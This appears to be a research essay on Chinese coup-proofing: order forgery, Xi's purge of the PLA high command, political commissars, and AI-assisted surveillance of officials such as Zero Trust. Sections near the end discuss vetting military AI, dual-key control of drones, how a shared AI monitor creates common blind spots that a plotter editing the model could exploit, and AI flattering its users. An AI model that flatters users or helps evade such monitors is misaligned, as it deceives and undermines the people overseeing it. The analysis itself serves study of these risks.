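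Whether the chairman should accept a shorter chain of command depends on how often he expects officers to delay his orders and how often he expects someone to forge them. Officers can delay orders at any time, but a forger first has to obtain valid credentials. The shorter chain would be well worth having if only one crisis in a hundred involved stolen credentials. But if his own guards had seized him and whatever device proves his identity, the longer chain might be his only protection.

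Xi's political campaign for the system could make orders easier to forge. Officers have spent years studying the principle that the chairman decides all major military questions, and Snape observes that the party could treat even questioning Xi's military reforms as disloyalty. An officer who delays a suspicious order in the chairman's name therefore takes a serious risk, and a convincing video of the chairman might overcome the officer's doubts. The Chinese military has asked suppliers for software that replaces faces and heads in video, and for software that detects such replacements. Probasco and colleagues link the replacement software mainly to propaganda and psychological warfare, but plotters could also use it to fake an order from the chairman.

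The chairman could protect himself by requiring a second person to confirm any order to move troops near the capital. The theatre commander might call him back on a separate line, or a second official might hold a key needed to move the vehicles. That person could also stop the chairman's genuine orders, which is the power Xi took from the general departments. Automatic checks avoid this difficulty only if the people who maintain them are independent of the people who run the command network.

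Saunders also raises the possibility that Xi could let the Ministry of State Security or the Ministry of Public Security monitor the army, with access to its communications. The army has so far kept such outsiders away, and its control of military information has been one of its main sources of bureaucratic power. Outside monitors might notice a forged order or a doctored report that the Information Support Force had missed or helped to create. But their minister could then follow the army's movements during a crisis. If the monitors could also block the army's messages, the minister would have some of the power over troops that Xi took from the public security ministry when he put the armed police under the CMC.

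## The purge of China's high command since 2023

Xi Jinping has removed most of the generals who would have to carry out his orders in a crisis. Six generals joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022, and five have since been purged, including both vice-chairmen. In *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, the political scientist Taylor Fravel finds nothing like the purge in the army's history. Outsiders know about it mainly from short party notices and from noticing who has stopped appearing in public.

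### From the Rocket Force to the commission

The purge first targeted people who bought and operated missiles. In 2023 military investigators turned to the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) traces corrupt purchasing in the force back to its creation in 2015. The party has now purged all four of the force's past commanders.

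Li Shangfu, the defence minister, who had earlier run the army's equipment department, disappeared from public view in late August 2023 and lost his post that October. In June 2024 the party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, who had been the Rocket Force's first commander. Courts sentenced both men to death with a two-year reprieve in May 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

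Investigators also targeted officers who managed other officers' careers. Miao Hua headed the CMC's Political Work Department, where he kept the political files on senior officers and recommended people for promotion. The party suspended him in November 2024. He Weidong, a CMC vice-chairman, disappeared from public view in March 2025. On 17 October 2025 the party announced that it had expelled both men and seven other senior officers. According to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*, no serving vice-chairman was previously known to have been expelled from both the party and the army. Zhang Shengmin, who had run the commission's discipline body since 2017, replaced He Weidong within a week.

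That left Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman. He was 75 and one of the few Chinese generals who had fought in a war. His father had served with Xi's father in the 1940s, and in 2022 Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation into Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department.

State media reported on 28 August that Zhang had lost his seat on the state CMC, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved the commission's reports on Zhang and Liu and expelled them from the party and the army, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

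The Central Committee's Fifth Plenum, from 26 to 29 October, confirmed 33 expulsions, up from 14 a year earlier. Sixteen of the 33 were military figures. The total is the highest at any plenum since 1978, according to HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多*. The committee also added Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but filled none of the five empty seats on the CMC, so he and Xi remained its only members.

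### Counting officers who disappear

The most careful public count comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026). Its database lists 101 officers whom the party purged or may have purged between 2022 and 20 February 2026. It covers only generals, lieutenant generals and their naval equivalents, because too little is public about lower ranks.

The party had officially purged only 36 of the 101 officers, some of them after they retired. The other 65 were missing or had failed to appear at important meetings where the researchers expected them, which does not confirm that they were removed. An absent general might be ill, or might be under investigation and later cleared. Wang Qiang, who commanded the Central Theatre, disappeared, returned and was then replaced.

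Absence has nevertheless been a fairly good sign of trouble. In February, Lin and colleagues counted leaders of almost every theatre command as purged or possibly purged, although the party had expelled only one theatre commander. The October plenum then confirmed the expulsion of the Northern and Western commanders and the Eastern command's political commissar. World Journal's *5中全會「大清洗」34人 除黨籍數創文革來新高 胡春華露面* identifies their posts.

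Of the 47 officers who held the rank of full general in 2022 or reached it later, 41 were on the CSIS list. Xi himself had promoted 35 officers to that rank from 2020 onwards, and by February he had purged or possibly purged 29 of them (83%).

### Four explanations

Officials and analysts have offered four main explanations. They can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Who should fall | What should follow |
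|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Corrupt officers, however useful to Xi | Cleaner contracts and promotions |
| Obstruction of Xi's orders | Officers in charge of programmes that lagged | Successors who speed those programmes up |
| Rivalry between networks | One group of associates | Another group in their posts |
| Pre-emption of a threat | Officers able to move troops or rally colleagues | Divided powers, or posts left empty |

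Corruption was extensive. In August 2026 a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of the defence industry regulator, to ten years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) between 2008 and 2025, according to Reuters' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). The party accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of wrongdoing involving "exceptionally large" sums, as The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* reports. State television said they had also abused their positions to help others win promotion.

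But corruption was so widespread that it does not by itself explain why some officers fell and others did not. The 2023 inquiry into the equipment department brought down Li Shangfu but spared Zhang Youxia, who had run the department before him. Saunders also cites Joel Wuthnow's finding that Xi's first round of purges, a decade ago, left most operational commanders in place even though many were complicit in corruption. Xi probably changed his mind about the generals for some reason other than new evidence of bribery.

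Obstruction is the explanation closest to the official charge in January. *PLA Daily* wrote that Zhang and Liu had "seriously trampled on and undermined" the chairman responsibility system. *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang, 2026), a Jamestown Foundation analysis, compares this with the newspaper's editorial on He Weidong three months earlier, which accused him only of undermining the system. Tang takes "undermining" to mean diluting Xi's orders and "trampling" to mean defying them openly.

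Tang traces the defiance to a disagreement over training. American intelligence officials have said that Xi wanted the army ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, which would require its services to fight together. By early 2026 the army had new models for basic and combined training but none for joint training. In a November 2025 article, Zhang prioritized fixing known weaknesses by 2027 and listed a major improvement in joint operations among the goals for 2035. Tang argues that this difference of opinion became visible disobedience when the annual training plan began in January.

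This argument relies heavily on the wording of editorials, and later wording weakens it. The editorial on He had accused him of abandoning his original mission and losing his party principles, but the January editorial on Zhang and Liu did not accuse them of either. Tang took this as a sign that personal corruption was not the main reason for their fall. In September, however, state television used almost the same phrases about Zhang and Liu, along with the bribery charges. Officials may simply have wanted a stronger criminal case. Zhang had also published his timetable in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, so he seems unlikely to have meant it as defiance of the party's leader.

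Better evidence for a quarrel is that neither Zhang nor Liu mentioned the chairman responsibility system in their speeches at the legislature's March 2025 session. They had mentioned it in earlier years, and officers routinely praise the system to show loyalty. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that Xi has also complained that officials ignore some directives or apply them wrongly, but he was talking about the whole party. A sharp speedup in joint training now would support Tang's account.

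Rivalry between networks fits the first part of the purge better than the second. Many of the generals expelled in October 2025 had served in the Eastern Theatre Command or the former Nanjing Military Region, where He and Miao had connections. CNA's *Fall of the 'Fujian clique'* describes a group that Xi had known since his years as an official in Fujian province. Their removal looked like a victory for Zhang Youxia until he too was purged three months later. Saunders thinks Xi isolated Zhang in stages and probably tried to convince him that he was part of the solution.

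The purge also reached Xi's own staff. Zhong Shaojun became Xi's secretary in 2002, followed him to Beijing and later directed the CMC's General Office, which handles the commission's paperwork. The October plenum first officially confirmed that Zhong and Fang Yongxiang, another former director of the office, had been expelled from the party, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务*. Zhong's career depended on Xi, so his fall is hard to describe as one army network defeating another. The clearest winners so far are Zhang Shengmin and the two air force officers who were the only people Xi promoted to full general in 2025.

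The remaining possibility is that Xi acted because of what Zhang could do. Lin and colleagues report speculation that Zhang had gained too much influence in the army. He had the seniority and connections to bring other generals together. Xi has left Zhang's seat empty, perhaps to avoid giving a successor the same advantages, or perhaps because he is still looking for someone he trusts.

A leader can purge commanders pre-emptively even when no plot exists. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Central Committee claimed that the party had removed "serious dangers hidden within" the party, the state and the military. But that passage covers the whole period since Xi took office and gives no details. No official has identified a unit that moved without orders or accused Zhang of planning to seize power. Anonymous sources told the *Wall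 Street Journal* that he had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, but the September charges, as The Straits Times reported them, do not mention espionage.

The evidence best supports a mixed explanation. Corruption made almost any general easy to remove, and Xi seems to have targeted Zhang because he no longer trusted him to use his influence as Xi wanted. It is unclear whether Zhang lost that trust over training, his personal following or both. A trial may not settle this, since the party kept its political accusations against Bo Xilai out of his trial.

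### Autonomy in exchange for loyalty

Saunders thinks the purge may mark the end of what scholars call "conditional compliance", a tacit bargain in which the party let generals run most military affairs and the generals stayed politically loyal. Xi claimed the right to decide everything, but until recently he respected many of the army's customs. Each part of the force got its share of senior posts, officers advanced with their age group, and the army's own commissars and inspectors policed it.

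The bargain could explain why Zhang and Xi saw the same conduct so differently. If Zhang thought the training schedule was a professional matter for the generals, he could have resisted Xi's deadline and still considered himself loyal. Xi no longer accepted that limit on his authority, so he could have seen the same resistance as trampling on that authority. Tang's and Saunders's accounts are therefore compatible, although neither Tang nor Saunders has direct evidence of what the two men said to each other.

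This arrangement used to give the most protection to officers who plan and command operations, but they have lost it. They make up 61% of the serving officers in the CSIS database. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, has spent his career in political and disciplinary work. But the bargain has not ended completely. The army's own discipline body conducted the purge, and no civilian agency has publicly taken over its job. Saunders also expects that a successor with less power than Xi and fewer contacts in the army might have to give the generals back some of their autonomy.

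### Missiles, space and AI

The purge has reached the companies that build China's weapons. The October expulsions included Yuan Jie, former chairman of the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, and Zhang Zhongyang, former general manager of the country's main space contractor. They also included former heads of the state nuclear and shipbuilding companies, according to The Tribune. Zhang Youxia once oversaw weapons development and the crewed space programme, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

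The effect on output is harder to judge. Analysts think the investigations have slowed purchases of advanced weapons and reduced some large defence companies' revenue, according to the Macedonian newspaper Republika (2026). A manager who might go to prison over a contract has reason to delay signing it. Yet China has continued to unveil new weapons, though its engineers must have begun many of them before the purge. Delays in current projects may not show for years, and honest purchasing could eventually produce better equipment.

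Even less is known about the purge's effect on military AI. The expelled officers included Zhao Xiaozhe, a deputy director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which advises on new military technology. The party has not published details of his case. Zhang Youxia's November article listed networked information systems and unmanned, intelligent warfare as urgent priorities, so these programmes may have lost a powerful supporter. But Xi wants them too, and nobody has identified an AI project that the party cancelled because of the purge.

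For a seizure of power, it matters more that the purge had, as of February, largely spared the people who run the army's networks. The Cyberspace Force had kept its leaders. The Information Support Force, whose network carries the chairman's orders, had kept its commander but probably lost its political commissar. Both forces were created only in 2024, so their leaders have had less time to build followings or take bribes. For now, though, many of them have more experience in their posts than the officers who command the troops.

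### Are frightened generals more dangerous?

The purge proves that Xi could remove his top general, but it does not prove that the general had been plotting, and it leaves unclear how safe Xi feels. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told the BBC that the campaign will grow or shrink with Xi's sense of security, whatever the actual level of corruption. In Sudduth's model, by contrast, leaders purge when they are strong enough to get away with it. The BBC counted 35 Central Committee members removed in Xi's first term, five in his second and 51 so far in his third, according to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*. Sudduth would expect a steady rise under a leader who took office by the normal procedure, but removals fell in Xi's second term.

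Saunders warns that repeated purges could lead scared generals to try to remove Xi. A general has less to lose by joining a plot if neither loyalty nor retirement keeps him safe. He Weidong owed his rapid promotion to Xi, Zhang Youxia had family ties to Xi, and 11 of the officers on the CSIS list had already retired.

A plotter still has to find accomplices. Fear may lead a colleague to join him, but it may also lead the colleague to save himself by reporting the approach. Zhang Shengmin may be an example. Saunders cites evidence that Zhang was under investigation in September 2023 and concludes that he must at some point have turned on his peers and helped Xi build cases against them.

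The generals also have few natural leaders left. In February permanent appointees held only 11 of 52 key posts, and acting officers held another 23. An acting commander may not know his counterparts well, and he has a promotion to lose. Lin and colleagues found that the army kept up its routine operations but seemed to struggle with complicated ones. The army took 12 and 19 days to launch its two big exercises around Taiwan in 2025, compared with three or four days in 2024. Organizing a coup in secret would be harder than organizing an exercise. Xi would face some of the same problems if he needed these officers to rescue him.

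Suppose a plot needs five commanders, and each has a one in five chance of agreeing to join. The chance that all five agree is about 0.03%. If fear raises each commander's chance to two in five, the combined chance rises to about 1%, which is over thirty times higher but still small. If AI let a plot succeed with only two commanders, fear would raise the chance of recruiting both from 4% to 16%. These probabilities are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the commanders decide independently. But the purge has frightened all of them at once, so they might be more likely to agree together, or to inform on one another.

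## Political commissars and party committees: safeguard or opening

A general who wants to recruit five commanders also has to deal with their political commissars, who answer for their units' loyalty. Each commissar must join the plot, fail to notice it or lose the means to report it. The Chinese Communist Party has relied on this arrangement for almost a century. Xi has now purged some of the people who ran it, and the units they watched are starting to depend on software that a commissar has no obvious way to judge.

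### Who decides inside a unit

In Chinese units from the regiment upwards, the commander and the commissar are equals, and neither is supposed to take a major decision alone. Those decisions belong to the unit's party committee and, from day to day, to a standing committee of five or six senior officers. It settles all "major issues", including operations, personnel and supplies. The commissar usually serves as its secretary and the commander as deputy secretary, according to Yuhan Lim's *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026). Each carries out his own part of the committee's decisions. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, adds that the two must agree on major decisions.

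The commissar also tells the commander's direct superior how the commander is performing, although he does not formally grade the commander. Bullard notes in *Political Commissar System* that the commissar helps soldiers with their personal problems. He may therefore know who is in debt, who has a sick parent and who hates the commander.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to take his troops into Beijing without authority. The brigade's party standing committee is supposed to discuss the move first, so even if the commissar is in the plot, three or four other officers will hear of it. But in an emergency the commander may decide alone and report to the committee afterwards, and Yuhan Lim points out that the definition of an emergency can be too vague. A commander who claimed that terrorists had seized the television headquarters could justify acting without consulting the committee.

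Erickson (2009) writes that even in ordinary business, officers may struggle to decide which matters are important enough for the committee. He credits the system with preventing rash decisions, but warns that it might slow the deployment of troops. That delay could help a captive leader by slowing a brigade marching against him, but it could also slow one coming to free him.

Party lines of command can also change during an operation. Snape describes rules on which party organizations a theatre command's committee obeys, and which it directs, during "battle tasks". Plotters who could declare a battle task might be able to change which committee a brigade answers to.

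Even if a commander and commissar agree, they still face officers they do not control. Until 2016 the General Political Department oversaw most of the army's personnel, discipline and security work. Pan Jinzhang (2016), a retired Taiwanese colonel, explains that its successor, the Political Work Department, kept personnel management, party organization and political education, while Xi set up a new discipline commission. Another commission took over military security, prosecutors and courts. The party revised its rules for political work in 2021 without immediately publishing the full text. In *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*, two Taiwanese officers, 陳 and 莊 (2021), take the revision as further evidence that the party divides power among the bodies that watch the army.

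A plotter who wins over only one of the personnel, discipline and security chains is still exposed to the other two. Personnel officers help decide whether his friends command the units near the capital. Discipline inspectors receive the complaint if one of those friends talks, and security officers can investigate and arrest the plotter.

### Do commissars watch the army or join it?

The Bolsheviks created military commissars in 1918, when they needed former tsarist officers to win the civil war but did not trust them. An officer's order was valid only with the commissar's signature. Soviet leaders later gave up this system to speed up decisions, then brought it back in 1937, during Stalin's purge of the army, and again after the German invasion of 1941. In October 1942 they settled on a single commander with a political deputy. The secret police kept their own officers in the units, and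 these officers reported outside the army. China's Red Army appointed its first commissars in 1929, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*, and China still treats commissar and commander as equals.

Western scholars of the Soviet army disagreed about what its political officers did. Roman Kolkowicz argued in *The Soviet Military and the Communist Party* (1967) that they were the party's agents in a lasting conflict between an army that wanted professional independence and a party that wanted control. William Odom replied in the 1970s that Soviet officers were party members with much the same outlook as civilian officials, so disputes were between groups that contained both rather than between the army and the party. In *Commissars, Commanders, and Civilian Authority* (1979), Timothy Colton concluded that political officers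 mostly helped commanders and often covered for their failures. He thought the army obeyed largely because the party gave officers much of what they wanted.

The three accounts imply different responses to a plot. In Kolkowicz's account, the commissar reports it. In Odom's, he takes a side in a dispute within the party, possibly the same side as his commander. In Colton's, he is used to hiding small problems for a colleague and may take too long to decide that the plot is more serious.

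Chinese officers' careers look more like those Odom and Colton describe. Many political officers begin on the command track. Yuhan Lim cites an analysis of former air force commissars, in which five had already held senior command posts and three went on to command the air force. During a clash with Vietnamese forces in 1988, the commissar of the frigate Yingtan took over from its captain. A plotter who recruits only the commissar may therefore already have someone able to replace the commander. Some scholars argue that commissars are the junior partners, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on party committees. Lim considers the evidence for this uncertain.

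Matthews's finding that political officers prevent coup attempts also gives Kolkowicz some support, since it is easier to explain if plotters expect commissars to report them. The accounts may also apply to different offences. A commissar who takes a share of a bribe gains from keeping quiet, whereas one who hears about a coup risks execution if he says nothing and can expect a reward if he reports it. Widespread corruption is therefore weak evidence that commissars would tolerate a plot, although it does give plotters a way to blackmail them.

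### The monitors who fell

As head of the Political Work Department, Miao Hua could do great damage without recruiting for a coup, because his files and recommendations could influence who commanded the army for years ahead. If he favoured his associates, as accounts of the Fujian network suggest, one group had gained control of part of the personnel system. That would also help explain why so many of the generals Xi promoted were later purged. No official has publicly said that Miao planned to use those officers against Xi.

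Saunders thinks corruption among the monitors defeated Xi's 2016 reforms, and he names Miao and Zhong Shaojun as probable examples. Zhong's case is more worrying for Xi, because Zhong was his own civilian aide, while Miao had made his career in the armed forces. The discipline commission, whose job was to watch the party committees, did not prevent widespread corruption either.

Zhang Shengmin has done much better out of monitoring. He started as a propaganda officer and in 2014 became head of the political department of the Second Artillery Corps, according to The Young Reporter (2025). The corps later became the Rocket Force, where the current purge began. He had already introduced 16 rules there on what party officials could say, as UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo* recounts from a Japan Times report. His promotion to the Politburo in October 2026 was the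 first outside a party congress since 1994, according to the analyst Neil Thomas in Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*

Reports differ on whether Zhang Shengmin still has a formal discipline post. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) lists one, but RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo* says he ran the discipline body only until July. AskFuzz's *China promotes two generals after anti-corruption purge* (2026), citing Xinhua, names Zhang Shuguang as his successor. If he has been replaced, Xi has again separated discipline from the vice-chairmanship. Either way, Zhang Shengmin still knows what years of investigations found about his colleagues.

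Still, he would be unlikely to lead a coup himself. He has never commanded troops in the field, as Jaehwan Lim (2026) notes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, and soldiers might take him no more seriously than they took Zhang Chunqiao in 1976. His files would be most useful to a partner whom the troops would follow.

The Central Military Commission is the army's highest party committee, and Jaehwan Lim argues that it cannot function as one with only two members. In April 2026 a newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) carried an official report that the army was improving decision rules and oversight in committees at corps level and above. But the commission consists of Xi and one general, who needs Xi's approval to hold a meeting. It has lost almost all of whatever power it once had to refuse its chairman, and a leader's takeover would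 require that loss.

### Four ways to replace the broken controls

Saunders considers four approaches Xi could take. One is to keep the present structure and promote younger generals. Most operational commanders serve in one region until they reach the grade of deputy corps leader, so younger officers should have fewer allies in other regions and may be more compliant. But Xi would still be choosing from officers who came up through a corrupt system.

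Xi could also tighten political work and inspection by monitoring generals' communications more closely, checking contracts more strictly and regularly rotating the monitors. He has already tried much of this. To make it work, he would have to choose senior officers himself or find someone he trusted to do it. AI would make the generals' messages easier to search, but Xi would still depend on whoever reported the results to him.

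A harsher option is to transfer and purge senior officers so often that none feels secure enough to disobey. But they would then have little time to learn their jobs or build the working relationships they need in a war, and frightened generals might try to remove Xi. In a force that relied on AI, constant transfers might also leave technicians as the only people who stayed long enough to understand the systems.

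Xi could instead let the civilian security ministries watch the army, but this would let a minister follow the army's movements in a crisis. He could also give those ministries and the armed police more of the army's internal security work.

Saunders doubts that any of these will solve the problem. He expects younger generals, modest improvements in political work and monitoring, and more of Xi's own time spent on the problem. Events since then have been consistent with this. In July Xi appointed a new air force commander along with the new discipline chief. In October the CCP Central Committee called for more education in loyalty and closer vetting of members' "party spirit".

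### What the army writes about AI and loyalty

In June 2026 the military's National University of Defense Technology invited papers on 33 topics in political work. The topics included the use of AI agents and "digital humans", the division of political work between people and machines, and how a party committee should lead operations in an intelligentized war. The list shows what the university wants people to study, but it doesn't show whether the army has built any such systems.

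One topic was the "value alignment" of large AI models used for political work, which means making their answers fit the values the party wants. This would clearly include a model used to teach recruits party history. None of the 33 topics explicitly covers vetting a model that plans operations or flies aircraft, although such a model would matter far more in a coup. Papers on party committee leadership or unmanned operations might still discuss such vetting.

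The army assessed loyalty before it had such models. PLA Daily (2021) told party committees to strengthen loyalty vetting and carry out regular "political check-ups", without mentioning AI. Probasco and colleagues found military requests for face and gait recognition and for tools to recover deleted data, which they link partly to protecting military sites. Security officers could use the same tools on their colleagues. Huang (2022) reports in *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* that a civilian institute in Hefei claimed in a promotional video to have software that measures party members' loyalty. The video is poor evidence that the software works.

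Official writing gives the commander the main role in controlling military AI. Jaehwan Lim searched *PLA Daily* from 2018 to mid-2026 and found that articles giving human commanders the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Operational reasons for human command appeared more than 20 times as often as reasons based on party control. These are keyword counts, and he warns that professional language can serve political purposes. Even so, the newspaper's usual reason for keeping a human in charge is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for war, which requires an accountable commander but not a commissar who has to agree with him.

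The newspaper has also warned that AI systems can flatter their users, which could reinforce commanders' prejudices and lead them to ignore alternatives, according to the South China Morning Post. Flattery would make a model particularly unreliable for assessing loyalty. An inspector who suspected a general might get a report that confirmed his suspicion, and a commissar who wanted to protect a friend might get one that cleared the friend.

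Jaehwan Lim argues that officers who fear a purge will send up false reports, corrupting the data that military AI learns from. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against fabricated training results, but he found no article in the newspaper that connected the purge to bad AI data. Political files could be corrupted too. If Miao sold or traded recommendations, a model trained on his department's records might learn to favour the kind of officer who paid. If engineers trained it on the list of purged generals instead, it would learn whom Xi had come to distrust, which may not be the same as who was disloyal.

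### A drone unit with ten operators

Suppose the army gives a drone unit the status of a regiment because its aircraft can do a regiment's work. The unit has only ten operators, a commander and a commissar. Plotters have seized the leader and want the unit to stop a column of troops coming to free him. The commander has joined the plot.

Suppose a unit has ten operators, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being willing to join an attack that takes six aircraft. If each aircraft needs its own operator, at least six must agree, and the chance that six or more are willing is less than 1%. If one operator can fly all six aircraft, the commander needs only one who is willing, and the chance that the unit has at least one is 89%. The other nine can then refuse without affecting the attack, unless they raise the alarm or disable the control station.

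The commander still has to work out which operator would help him before he asks any of them. A disloyal commissar could tell him whom to approach, because commissars hear the operators' grievances and know what is in their files. A loyal commissar is one of the few people left whose objection could matter, because he can warn headquarters and the operators might listen to him.

If the aircraft need no operators, the commissar's refusal matters only if the software requires his approval as well as the commander's. Engineers could build in dual command by giving each man a key and requiring both keys for an attack. This would give the commissar a firmer veto than he has now, when a commander can act first and report later. An emergency override would let a plotting commander bypass the commissar, but without one, an enemy could disable the unit by killing the commissar. If a higher headquarters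 could send orders directly to the aircraft, neither man could block those orders.

Somebody would also have to vet the model. A commissar can judge an operator by reading his file, talking to him and watching how he behaves with his friends. To judge the model, he would need to know what data its developers used, who can change it after testing and whose orders it accepts. The Political Work Department has the authority to ask about loyalty, but its officers are trained to manage people. The developers have the skill to vet the model but would be checking their own work. Discipline inspectors might discover that an engineer had taken a bribe but be unable to find what he had changed in the model.

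A technical team could test the model and check after every update that the aircraft are running the approved version. The team should not belong to the developer or report to the unit's commander. Its members would be valuable recruits for a plotter, so the party would have to watch them as carefully as it watches the operators.

### When separate monitors stop being separate

Suppose the personnel, discipline and security chains each have a 40% chance of discovering and reporting a plot. If they work independently, the plot stays hidden 22% of the time. But if the heads of all three owe their careers to one patron and fail to report in the same cases, three chains may be no better than one, and the plot stays hidden 60% of the time.

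Now suppose all three chains use the same AI model to choose which officers to investigate, and it detects 60% of plots. That is better than any one chain managed alone. But if the investigators look only at the officers it flags, they will all miss the same 40% of plots, nearly twice as many as when the three chains worked separately. The shared model would have to detect 78% of plots to match the separate chains. A plotter who could edit the model would also escape all three. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever separate offices rely on one system.

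Commissars and party committees are most likely to prevent factional capture when the military and party chains of command use separate data and their heads have no common patron. The commissar also needs a way to stop an order, or at least to report it to someone outside his own chain who will act. Wang Lijun's complaints about Bo Xilai went to the right office but achieved nothing. In AI-equipped units, people other than the developers must be able to inspect the software, and the commander must not be able to bypass the commissar's consent by declaring an emergency.

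The same system is vulnerable to capture when one official influences both promotions and investigations, or when monitors share in the corruption they are supposed to report. Another danger is that the commissar keeps his title and committee seat after a network administrator has started making the real decisions. Superiors would keep trusting his reports that the unit was loyal, although he could vouch only for the people in it.

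Having Xi appoint every monitor would not solve this, because it would protect him against some factions but leave the rest of the leadership with no independent check on him. He also cannot know hundreds of officers personally, so someone has to tell him whom to trust. Miao did much of that work until 2024. UA.News reports that Zhang Shengmin may now help select and vet the army's new commanders, and that he may have to answer for any who later turn out to be corrupt.

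## Data systems that watch officials

China's civilian discipline inspectors have to watch tens of millions of officials. In 2025 they opened 1.012 million cases, punished 983,000 people and detained 47,000, according to Li Xi's January 2026 work report to the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which he heads. In 2018 they punished 621,000 people, a record at the time, according to China Leadership Monitor. People still investigate and decide these cases, but they increasingly use software to help choose whom to investigate.

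### From Zero Trust to national platforms

The best-known early system was Zero Trust, a pilot that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and party inspectors built together. In 2019 the South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* described how it worked. The software drew on more than 150 government databases and mapped officials' social relationships. It detected when an official, a relative or a friend suddenly had more savings, bought a car or bid for a government contract. It then estimated the chance that corruption was the reason, and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set threshold. Inspectors had trained it by labelling suspicious entries in old data by hand. It produced poor explanations for its conclusions, so a person still had to check each one.

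The researchers said the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The figure includes only officials found to have broken the rules, and the article does not say how many others the software wrongly flagged.

Some later accounts exaggerate how widely the pilot was shut down. The newspaper named three local governments that had stopped using it, all in Hunan province, but Xiong's *The Sword That Cuts Inward* describes this as a suspension in several provinces. Inspectors in Ningxiang and Xiushui still used the system, though the Ningxiang inspector said his agency was one of the few left and was under enormous pressure. The claim that officials switched the system off because it worked too well is partly a guess, since it comes from the system's own researchers and no local authority commented. But the researchers had expected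 resistance, and ran the pilot in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote, to avoid provoking powerful officials.

The party has kept pursuing data systems that watch officials. Li's report tells inspectors to use a "public power" data platform that tracks officials' decisions in real time. It also calls for algorithms to help assess leads, question suspects and review cases, and for further work on a national data centre for the inspectorate. In 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and seven other agencies issued guidelines for AI that flags suspicious bidding documents and supervises the committees that review bids, according to StratNews Global's *Xi Pushes AI to Root Out Bidding Corruption*.

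Zhejiang province already has such a system. Xiong reports that its developers turned more than 1,000 past cases into about 2,900 models, connected the system to 153 government systems and produced 198,000 high-level alerts, of which inspectors verified 73%. He gives no sources and writes as an enthusiast, so his figures may be unreliable. One result has better support. State television reported that inspectors detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in the province, after AI flagged several public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

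Inspectors have also begun to use language models. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a 2025 commentary, describes how inspectors in the northeastern city of Suihua used a DeepSeek model to find dead people still receiving old-age subsidies. In another case, a DeepSeek tool traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, which would supposedly have taken people three months.

Most of these targets are minor, but investigators also used data analysis against someone much more senior, Li Yong, the former general manager of China's main offshore oil company. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang 2026) reports that investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections. In August 2025, a court sentenced him to 14 years for bribery. His case differs greatly from a plot by a Politburo member, but tracing a man's business partners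 takes much the same skill as tracing his political allies.

The national system's progress is unclear. Takshashila Institution's *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* (2026) says the inspectorate wants algorithms to track capital flows, shareholdings and family ties across departments. But Yang attributes that proposal to a university scholar urging the authorities to build such platforms, and Li's report does not mention tracing family ties. Wang and Li's Chinese study of digital supervision, *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径* (2026), finds that the tools often fail to take hold because they clash with how the organizations work.

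### Who may search the records

No single office seems to own all this data. Ministries, banks and local governments keep their own records, and inspectors have to get access to them. In 2019 some officials questioned Zero Trust's access to sensitive databases because no law or regulation authorized it. An inspector in Xiushui said no official wanted to hand over data, but that they usually did under some pressure.

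Li's report now requires strict approval before anyone collects or searches data, but it does not say who gives that approval. Whoever approves these requests will know which officials are under suspicion, often before those officials' superiors do. Data sharing is also incomplete. In June 2026 Gong, in *Empowering the High-Quality Development of Discipline Inspection and Supervision Work via Digitalization*, was still urging the party to combine its financial, licensing and personnel records. Gong wants the party's political requirements built into the rules that trigger warnings. Gong also wants audits to prevent bias and abuse of power, but an auditor might struggle to tell whether a requirement serves the party or a faction within it.

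The Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) do not specify how government bodies should choose a model. If party inspectors have similar freedom, a provincial leader could influence which model is used to monitor his own province.

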